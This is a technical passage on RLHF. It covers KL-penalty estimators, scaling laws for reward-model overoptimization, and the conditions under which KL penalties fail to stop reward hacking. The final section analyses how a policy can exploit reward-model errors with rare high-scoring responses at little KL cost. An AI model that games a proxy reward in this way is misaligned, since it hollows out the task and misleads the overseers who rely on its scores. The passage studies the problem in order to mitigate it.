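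The opposite divergence also penalizes different behavior. Raising a one-in-a-million response to a probability of one half gives a divergence of only 0.69 nats, instead of 6.2 in the intended direction, but completely dropping a response that the reference model often gives makes it infinite. A penalty with k3 in the loss should therefore preserve variety better but do less to prevent strange, high-scoring text, which is a poor tradeoff if the main worry is an exploitable reward model. Tang and Munos call this use of k3 a bug. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats both directions as legitimate and derives a correct loss for each. Both positions are reasonable, but a developer who picked k3 to reduce noise probably didn't mean to change the objective.

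### What the four configurations do in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trying k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition math problems with a verifiable reward, at β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each update used fresh rollouts, with five responses of up to 1,024 tokens per prompt.

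| Configuration | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | unbiased | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero on average | often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | biased | stable |

These results fit the derivation well. With k1 in the loss, the stable runs performed about the same as runs with no penalty. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, probably because of the added noise. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed, as expected from a penalty that can push the policy away from the reference model.

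Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable configurations on two sets of math problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Qwen at β = 0.05, putting k1 in the reward beat putting k3 in the loss by an average of 19.06% on the science questions and 6.21% on math. These are relative gains, so a 19% gain would raise a score of 50% to about 60%. For Llama, the gain from k1 in the reward was larger on math (15.94%) than on science (3.65%). These results are good evidence that k1 in the reward did better in these runs, but not that it specifically helps with unfamiliar tasks.

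Another experiment suggests that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimator. Adding an estimator to both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the product rule, so even k3 gives the right gradient. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way for 150 steps at β = 0.1, k3 in both places beat k3 in the loss alone on every evaluation and had the best results of all on the science questions.

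Tang and Munos found a much smaller difference. They trained an 8B Llama model on the same math problems and plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference model, and the curves for k3 in the loss and the correct gradient were similar. They attribute this to the policy staying close to the reference model, where the two divergences are nearly equal.

Much of the disagreement may arise because Tang and Munos compared training reward at equal KL, while Shah and colleagues compared test accuracy at equal β. A given β constrains the policy by different amounts in the two configurations, so part of the gain that Shah and colleagues report could come from a better effective penalty strength. Strength did matter in their experiments, since lower values of β gave higher scores in both stable configurations. Shah and colleagues also measured the policies' entropy and the KL divergence in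 the opposite direction, and concluded that neither directly explained the gap. A comparison at equal KL on the same test questions would help settle the disagreement.

Putting k1 in the reward is still the safer default for anyone who wants the standard objective, because it is the simplest way to get the correct gradient. verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL all support this, though verl and SkyRL require explicit settings. Lambert notes that the open-instruct library puts its penalty directly in the loss.

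### Correcting for old rollouts

Everything so far assumes that the current policy generated the text. In most large runs an earlier version did, so the averages are wrong. If the behavior policy in the close two-token example had sampled the tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the average of k3 would be 0.022, still near the true 0.0204, but the average of k1 would be 0.142, about seven times the true value. A KL curve computed from stale rollouts can therefore be badly misleading. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 on such text is still a kind of distance between the two models but no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction.

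Multiplying each sample by its importance ratio, w, corrects this. In the example, the ratios are 0.625 and 2.5, and the weighted average of k1 is again 0.0204. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO applies such a ratio to the reward part of its loss but not to the KL part.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the same correction in a production system. DeepSeek kept k3 in the loss but multiplied it by w:

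penalty = β · w · (r − 1 − log r).

This corrects more than staleness. The ratio w depends on the current policy, so automatic differentiation also goes through w and recovers the term that the loss placement normally misses. The gradient at each token is

w · (r − 1 − log r) · ∇log π + w · (1 − r) · ∇log π = w · (−log r) · ∇log π.

All the terms in r cancel except log r, which leaves the correct gradient for the token's KL divergence. This holds even for fresh rollouts, where w equals 1 but its derivative is not zero.

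DeepSeek was most concerned about tokens whose probability has fallen close to zero under the current policy. Suppose the behavior policy gave a token probability 0.1, the current policy gives it 0.001, and the reference model gives it 0.5. With plain k3 in the loss, the factor in front of ∇log π is 1 − 500 = −499, so this one token could dominate the update. With the correction, the factor is 0.01 · log(0.001/0.5), or about −0.06. DeepSeek reports that such huge factors made updates noisy and training unstable, and that the correction helps training converge stably. It gives no comparison of runs with and without the correction.

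Zhang and colleagues report large gains for their corrected methods. On the 2025 AIME, a math competition, one version reached 50.7% at the end of training with a 4B model, compared with 33.5% for GRPO. But that version also used a different clip and regularly replaced its reference model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the importance weight.

Even the corrected penalty is correct only for individual tokens. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that an unbiased correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens up to the current one, and that this product gets very noisy in long responses. Shah and colleagues conclude that none of their four configurations is unbiased for whole responses once rollouts are stale.

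They therefore tested the configurations in an asynchronous system. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for up to 350 steps with β set to 0.005. They used asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level allows staler rollouts. Training was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward, or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on math problems at level 10, where k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss on every evaluation.

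The penalty was more useful here than in the synchronous runs, where the policy without a penalty did best on a code-reasoning task with fresh rollouts. A likely reason is that pulling the policy toward a fixed point also limits how far it can move from the versions that generated its data, although the asynchronous experiments don't test this directly.

### Summing and averaging over tokens

An early token affects which tokens come later, and therefore how far the rest of the response drifts from the reference model. A penalty in the loss ignores this effect because it differentiates each token's term separately. Tang and Munos show that adding up correct token-level gradients gives only part of the gradient for the whole response. The full gradient weights each token's ∇log π by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. A penalty in the reward provides this weighting,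 as in the three-token example.

They measured the effect by training an 8B model to imitate a 70B one, with the KL divergence between them as the only objective. Using k3 in the loss barely reduced the divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced it more, and the gradient for whole responses reduced it faster still, especially with methods for lowering the gradient's noise. The two models started much further apart than a policy and its reference model usually are, so the difference between the methods is probably smaller in ordinary RLHF. It could matter more in long reasoning runs, where the policy has time to move far from the reference model.

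The effect of β also depends on whether the code sums or averages the token penalties. Suppose each token in a response contributes 0.01 nats to the KL estimate. Over 1,000 tokens the sum is 10 nats, and with β = 0.05 the response loses 0.5 points of reward. Over 4,000 tokens it loses 2 points, which outweighs a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Summing matches the objective but penalizes long responses more heavily. If the code subtracts the average instead, the penalty is 0.0005 at any length, which is negligible unless β is much larger.

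GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss and divides each token's reward and penalty terms by the response's length, so the balance between them within the response stays the same. But a token in a 100-token response then counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token response. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps this division in its objective, whereas Cursor removed it because it introduces a length bias. Shah and colleagues divided by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which gives every token equal weight.

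A team can also apply an estimator once to the whole response, using the product of the token ratios as r. This doesn't change k1, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, but it can make k3 much larger. If each of 1,000 tokens has log r = 0.01, the token-level values of k3 add up to 0.05, but k3 for the whole response is about 22,000. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports this kind of problem when working with whole responses from language models that don't generate text strictly from left to right. Of the three estimators, only k2 trained stably when used in the loss.

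## How far can a policy drift before true reward falls?

A KL estimate measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, but not whether it has moved too far. The proxy reward, the score being optimized, usually keeps rising throughout a run. But at some distance from the reference model, the gold reward, a score that stands for what people actually want, starts to fall. The distance at which this overoptimization starts depends on the reward model, its training data and the optimization method. The best-known measurements date from 2022 and used models that are now old and small.

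### A reward model in place of the labelers

The founding study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring the decline in true reward with human labelers would have been very expensive, because the differences are small and each point on a curve needs many comparisons. The researchers instead used the 6B reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" model in place of people. It labeled pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3M to 3B parameters on those labels. Because the gold model could score any response without human labeling, they could track both the proxy and gold rewards during optimization.

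The dataset had 100,000 synthetic comparisons, a tenth of them held out for validation. Each label favored the response that the gold model scored higher, so the labels had none of the noise from disagreement between people. The policies were GPT-3 models that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on the InstructGPT demonstrations, with 1.2B parameters in most experiments and 6B in a few. The team shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

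They optimized against the proxy with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. The PPO runs used no KL penalty, except in the experiments that tested the penalty. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It needs no training, and a larger n means stronger optimization.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winning response was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the winner was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are erratic like this, and a clear trend appears only in averages over many prompts.

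### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured distance as d = √KL, following *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Bai and colleagues had found that the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with √KL, and they explained this by considering a small change of size s to the starting policy. The KL divergence is zero at the starting policy and can't go below zero, so it grows like s². The reward grows like s, because the starting policy hasn't been tuned for this reward and there is no reason for it to be at a peak. The reward therefore grows like √KL, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

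In the 2022 study, the proxy reward also ended up growing roughly linearly with d. The gold reward rose and then fell, and two formulas fit it well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a is how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b is how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues write b as β, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.

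The peak is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n, this means a − 2b · d = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a gold reward of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, it means a − b · ln d − b = 0, which gives

d at the peak = exp(a/b − 1),

with a gold reward of b times that distance. If a = 1 and b = 0.4, which are made-up values, the peak is at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, or about 20 nats, and the gold reward there is 1.79. By about 148 nats the whole gain is gone.

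The location of the peak is very sensitive to b, as the same formula shows with a fixed at 1:

| b | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.09 |

A team that estimates b slightly wrong could therefore misjudge the best stopping point by a wide margin. Fortunately, the curve is quite flat near its top. At x times the best d, a policy keeps a fraction x · (1 − ln x) of the maximum gain, whatever a and b are. In terms of KL, that works out as follows:

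| KL reached, relative to the peak | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| one quarter | 85% |
| one half | 95% |
| double | 92% |
| four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

If the formula holds, stopping at half the ideal KL loses very little true reward, and stopping too early by a given factor loses less than stopping too late by the same factor.

The best-of-n formula is better supported than the one for reinforcement learning. The team chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, but the team kept it because alternatives with a finite slope extrapolated worse or needed a third constant.

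Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the overall pattern with open models. They used a 1.4B-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 7M to 1.3B parameters, and a 7B gold model trained on human preferences. They also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between labelers. Their results are good evidence that the rise and fall in true reward is not limited to GPT-3 models, though a 7B model is still only a crude approximation of human judgment.

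### Why doesn't the gold reward just level off?

Noise in the reward model can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both following a bell curve with an average of 0. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise:

expected gold reward = proxy reward · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

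If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, a proxy reward of 3 corresponds to an expected gold reward of 2. Optimizing the proxy therefore raises the expected gold reward by less than it raises the proxy reward, but never lowers it.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to the policy producing responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They think ordinary noise lowers a, while failures outside the training data determine b. This is an interpretation, but it fits their finding that b is smaller for larger reward models, which should generalize better. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that limiting the KL divergence guarantees good outcomes if the errors are independent and light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors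 are very rare, but not if they are heavy-tailed.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

To isolate the effect of reward model size, the 2022 study held the policy at 1.2B parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same value of *a* fit every reward model, while *b* fell roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. With a larger reward model, gold reward therefore peaked higher and at a larger KL. In the illustrative table above, lowering *b* from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak gold reward by about 70% and the KL at which it occurs more than fivefold.

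Bai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without a gold model. They split their human comparisons in half, trained one set of reward models on each half, optimized policies against the first set, and scored them with the second. The two scores agreed at first, but then the held-out score fell behind. Larger reward models, up to 52B, were more robust. Any team can run this check on its own data, but Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss errors that both halves share.

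With a reward model of 12M parameters, training on more comparisons also raised gold rewards and reduced overoptimization, but a and b didn't follow a clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and repeating the data barely helped. Random guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered this to 0.686, four passes to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons to 0.655. Larger models needed nearly as many comparisons as small ones to get past this threshold. That contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so the team warned that it might be an artifact of their setup.

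Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss. Validation loss seems much less useful for choosing among near-identical models. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and the one with the highest loss didn't overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.

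Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2B policy and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same, although a larger policy might be expected to find the reward model's flaws faster. This suggests that how far a policy can drift before gold reward falls depends mainly on the reward model. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards, so it is weak evidence about policies with hundreds of billions of parameters.

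### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct preference methods such as DPO skip the separate reward model. They train the policy on the comparisons themselves and treat β times the policy's log-ratio to the reference model as an implicit reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this avoids overoptimization. They trained policies of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with human-written ones.

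The win rate again rose and then fell as KL increased. With loose KL constraints, the 6.9B policies often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, and more training made them worse.

A policy can go wrong even with no reward model to exploit. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain two comparisons of A and B, with A preferred in one and B in the other. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for A and B. A policy that gives each of them a probability of 50% minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives each 0.1% and puts the other 99.8% on C, which no labeler saw. Real datasets leave almost all possible responses unconstrained in this way.

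The 1B policies showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the 6.9B policies were less prone to it. This is consistent with the 2022 result because the policy in these methods also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

The reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well. *RePO* (2025) applies the same formula to another direct method, redefining d as the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses, and also reports an accurate fit. A curve with two free constants that fits this widely is probably a convenient description of anything that rises and then falls, rather than a law specific to KL divergence.

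### A nat of best-of-n is not a nat of PPO

The two methods in the 2022 study peaked at very different distances from the starting model, and reinforcement learning used far more KL to get the same improvement. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had already noticed this difference in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). When PPO and best-of-n reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy was further from the starting model.

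For best-of-n, the divergence has a simple formula. Rank all possible responses by proxy score, and let u be the share of the starting policy's probability that lies below a given response. For one random response, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n · u^(n−1), so the log-ratio of the two densities is log n + (n − 1) · log u. Under the new density log u averages −1/n, which gives

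KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Reaching the 20 nats of the earlier example would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt.

Reinforcement learning drifts much faster. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. Some of that drift is unrelated to the reward. If PPO happens to make the policy write "but" where it used to write "however", the KL divergence rises, but neither the proxy nor the true reward changes. Best-of-n makes such changes only when they happen to coincide with a higher proxy score.

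Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a good measure of progress within one method but a poor way to compare methods. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against *proxy* reward. PPO had the larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first but reached a higher peak gold reward. A claim that a reward model is safe up to 20 nats of KL therefore means little unless it specifies the optimizer.

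Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n formula gives an upper bound on the divergence rather than its exact value. Their counterexample is a prompt with two possible responses, each with a probability of one half. At most, best-of-n can always return the better one, which has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

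The derivation fails when the same response can appear more than once among the n samples. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is nearly exact if n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. If no response has a probability above one in a million, n = 100 easily meets this condition, but n = 60,000 doesn't. The condition should usually hold for long answers but may fail for short ones such as "A sponge". The correction could compress the right-hand end of the 2022 best-of-n curves, but it doesn't affect the curves for reinforcement learning.

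*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound under more general conditions and gives bounds for other divergences. For the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting policy to best-of-n, the bound is n − 1 − log n, or about 992 nats at n = 1,000. This bound is large because best-of-n almost never returns the low-scoring responses that the starting policy often gives.

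### Does a KL penalty raise the peak?

In the 2022 study, the KL penalty had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalized run early. The team repeated the PPO run with several values of β, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2B parameters each. When they plotted gold reward against KL, all the runs followed the same curve, and a larger β only made a run settle at an earlier point on it.

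The penalty did increase the *proxy* reward at a given KL. This is expected in theory, since the optimum of the penalized objective has the highest proxy reward available at its KL. But the gold reward did not increase with it, so penalized runs had a wider gap between the two.

A KL penalty is useful even if it only acts like early stopping. An unpenalized run passes through its best point and keeps going, so someone has to stop it at the right time, whereas a penalized run can settle near a chosen distance from the reference model. But if the penalty has no other benefit, a team could avoid running the reference model by measuring gold reward at regular checkpoints and keeping the best one.

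The researchers caution that they had seen some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings. PPO's clipping also indirectly slows the policy's drift from its starting point. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they didn't know why.

Some teams at the time relied little on the KL penalty. Bai and colleagues thought it might be wholly unnecessary. They set β to 0.001, and their policies typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward difference of 0.1 changes a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%.

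Coste and colleagues found that a strong enough penalty does prevent overoptimization. With a single 44M reward model and 25% of the labels flipped, they needed β = 0.2 to eliminate the decline, but the policy ended with a significantly lower gold reward. They got better results by training five reward models and using either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, so a bad response received a high reward only if several models overrated it. A β of 0.01 was then enough to prevent the decline, with no notable loss in gold reward. A more robust reward therefore raises the curve described in the 2022 study, whereas the penalty only determines where on the curve the policy ends up.

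*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Its method discourages responses outside the range of the reward model's training data, instead of penalizing all movement equally. The method avoided overoptimization at larger KL distances than runs with an ordinary penalty could reach.

A finding from 2026 is harder to square with the idea that β only selects a stopping point. A reference reset replaces the reference model with the current policy partway through a run. If each stage reaches its optimum, the policy after k stages is proportional to

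π_ref · exp(k · reward/β),

which is also the optimum of a single run with the coefficient β/k. In theory, then, resetting the reference is just another way to use a smaller β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the two did reach matching proxy rewards in experiments, but the runs with resets had significantly higher gold rewards. Real runs don't reach the optimum, so the route they take can matter as well as the destination. Equal proxy reward doesn't guarantee equal KL, however, so this isn't a direct test of the 2022 claim.

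### How much drift can the preference data support?

The 2022 study found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They ask how much gold reward any policy can gain if its reward information comes from M comparisons and it may drift by at most K nats. Their answer is

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

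Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses, and p is the share of all responses in the model that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. That limit comes from drift when K is small and data is plentiful, and from the amount of data when K is large and data is scarce.

The bound comes from a deliberately simple model with a large pool of responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution. A prompt makes a random share p of them admissible. The policy receives the outcomes of M comparisons and must choose an admissible response.

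One part of the proof limits the gain from drift. It uses a standard inequality, which says that for any quantity f and any two distributions P and Q,

average of f under P ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log(average of exp(f) under Q).

Let P be the trained policy, Q the starting policy, and f the gold reward above average, multiplied by some positive number t. The starting policy doesn't know the rewards, so for a bell curve the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

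gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This bound holds for every t and is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it gives gain ≤ σ√(2K). The √KL trend of 2022 therefore appears in the theory as an upper bound.

The other part limits the gain from data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and only about 2pM of those are admissible for a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is just the average. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best of the responses the data cover, and the best of m draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log m). Substituting 1 + 2pM for m gives the second limit. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies whose gains match the bound up to a constant factor, so the bound can't be far too high within this model.

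To use the data fully without drifting for nothing, K should be about log(1 + 2pM). With p = 0.01 and σ = 1, the budgets would be:

| Comparisons | Supported KL (nats) | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.26 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.45 |

Each tenfold increase in data adds log 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the budget, but raises the maximum gain by less each time. In the table, the first tenfold increase raises it by 20% and the next by 14%. Changing p changes the budget, but hardly affects the 2.3 nats once pM is large.

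The experiments used more recent models than the 2022 study. A 70B reward model from Nvidia supplied the labels, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. The team sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in total. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then optimized against each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward at any optimization strength.

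Four curves were fitted to the peak rewards for the 0.6B proxy trained on clean labels and used with best-of-n sampling. R² is the share of the variation in those rewards that a curve explains.

| Peak gold reward grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish √(log M) from log M much less well, because the two curves, once rescaled, differ by at most about 4% of their total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, √(log M) fit best in eight, and log M fit slightly better in the two with the smallest proxy and noisy labels. Both curves imply that the returns to more data diminish quickly.

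The close fit also makes it unlikely that there is a threshold near 2,000 comparisons like the one in the 2022 study. Newer pretrained models probably need fewer examples to learn what a preference label means.

The formula has several limits as a guide to setting K. The experiments tested the height of the peak, but the fits didn't directly check the 2.3 nats per tenfold increase, which follows from the theory. Nobody knows p for a real dataset. The theory also treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated, whereas a real reward model is useful because it generalizes from the responses it learned from to others. Finally, because the bound never decreases, it shows where further drift can no longer raise true reward but not where drift starts to lower it.

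Most importantly for RLHF, Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy. Besides best-of-n, they tested reweighting, which weights each of the 8,192 sampled responses in proportion to exp(reward/β). This approximates the ideal optimum of the penalized objective, without the extra drift that PPO adds without raising reward. Since PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, a PPO run at 7.6 nats is probably much further from the limit of what its data can support than a best-of-n policy at the same KL. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

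### Does new data between rounds extend the budget?

The theory also assumes that someone chooses the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about the rewards. As described earlier, many teams instead collect new comparisons from the latest policy and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the gold reward becomes

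d · (a − b · ln d + b · ln k).

With a = 1 and b = 0.4, covering a total distance of 4.48 in three rounds instead of one would raise the gold reward from 1.79 to 3.76. The assumption about distances is rough, but in the earlier example with rounds of 0.43 and 0.83 nats, adding the values of d gives a total of 2.5 nats, which is closer to the true 3.19 than the 1.26 from adding the KL values. The formula is also too optimistic, because it implies that the peak gold reward rises in proportion to the number of rounds, without limit.

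Bai and colleagues tested whether fresh data help when the amount of data is fixed. They trained two 52B policies, each using about 44,000 comparisons. For the first, all the comparisons were of responses from early models. For the second, only a third came from that source, and the rest were split between best-of-n samples and RLHF policies from earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The quality of the responses being compared therefore matters as well as the number of comparisons, because comparing better responses trains the reward model to distinguish between the kinds of responses the policy will later produce.

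Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 410M policy and a 7B gold model, collecting new comparisons on 1,000 prompts each round. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third round. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the latest. Restarting each round from the supervised model was the most robust choice, because a policy that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. However, restarting also discards the distance the policy has already moved, whereas in the formula each new round can build on that distance.

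## When does a KL penalty fail to prevent reward hacking?

Reward hacking means scoring highly on a proxy reward by exploiting its errors instead of giving better responses. A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy away from the worst of these errors. The penalty fails if the policy can exploit an error with only a few of its responses, or if the reference model already gives such responses fairly often.

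### A small average can hide a large change

Suppose the reference model gives a certain response once in a million samples, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1,000. Ordinary responses score about 0. If the policy gives the faulty response 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its KL divergence is

0.01 · log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.08 nats.

The average proxy reward rises by 10 points. Even at β = 1, the penalty takes back only 0.08 of them.

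At the penalized optimum, however, the policy would give the faulty response almost every time rather than 1% of the time, and the KL divergence would rise to 13.8 nats, which is easy to notice. A low average is more likely to hide a hack that works on only some prompts. If one prompt in 100 has such a response and the policy always gives it there, the KL divergence averaged over all prompts is only 0.14 nats.

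### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a general version of this kind of example for proxy rewards that have a finite average and are heavy-tailed under the reference model. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of scoring above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases, so that e^(ax) · P(reward > x) grows without limit for every positive a. For any target average proxy reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference model, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

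To construct one, pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t. Each of these responses scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log(1 / P(reward > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, which counts as light, the logarithm grows as fast as t and the divergence levels off. The table uses c = 10, which raises the average reward by 10 to 15 points in every case.

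| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | KL if P(reward > x) = 1/x³ | KL if P(reward > x) = e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

If the true reward is light-tailed, it can't rise much at a low KL. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward ends up no higher than the reference model's. This doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true reward. The formula for the penalized optimum is also undefined, because a heavy tail in the proxy reward makes Z(x) infinite at every β.

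The light-tailed case needs more assumptions. If the proxy is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit. A light tail also limits how much proxy reward a policy can gain at low KL. If the proxy scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the σ√(2K) bound that Aouad and colleagues use would limit the gain to 0.4 points at 0.08 nats, compared with 10 in the opening example.

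### How realistic is the heavy-tailed case?

The available measurements suggest that reward models have light tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes tests of two reward models, a 1.4B model and the 7B Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify as light- or heavy-tailed.

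Samples of this size are too small to show what happens in one response in a million, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method for attacking language models. The best sequence was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. This result is reassuring for these two models, but the search covered a tiny share of possible sequences. It also did not account for how likely the text was, whereas reinforcement learning starts from responses the policy already gives.

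Light-tailed errors can still allow reward hacking if they depend on the quality of the response. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is exact except on responses with a true reward between −2 and −1, where it adds a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Almost all of the highest proxy scores then belong to responses in that range with large positive errors, so strong optimization pushes the true reward down toward −1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models seem to have light-tailed errors.

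Clipping rewards to a fixed range rules out unlimited gains at low KL, but β still has to be large enough. Suppose ordinary responses score 0.5 and a one-in-a-million hack gets the maximum score of 1. The optimal policy produces the hack about 2% of the time at β = 0.05 and almost every time at β = 0.02. Clipping can also remove real information. A trading system's profits may truly be heavy-tailed, and with clipped rewards it would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

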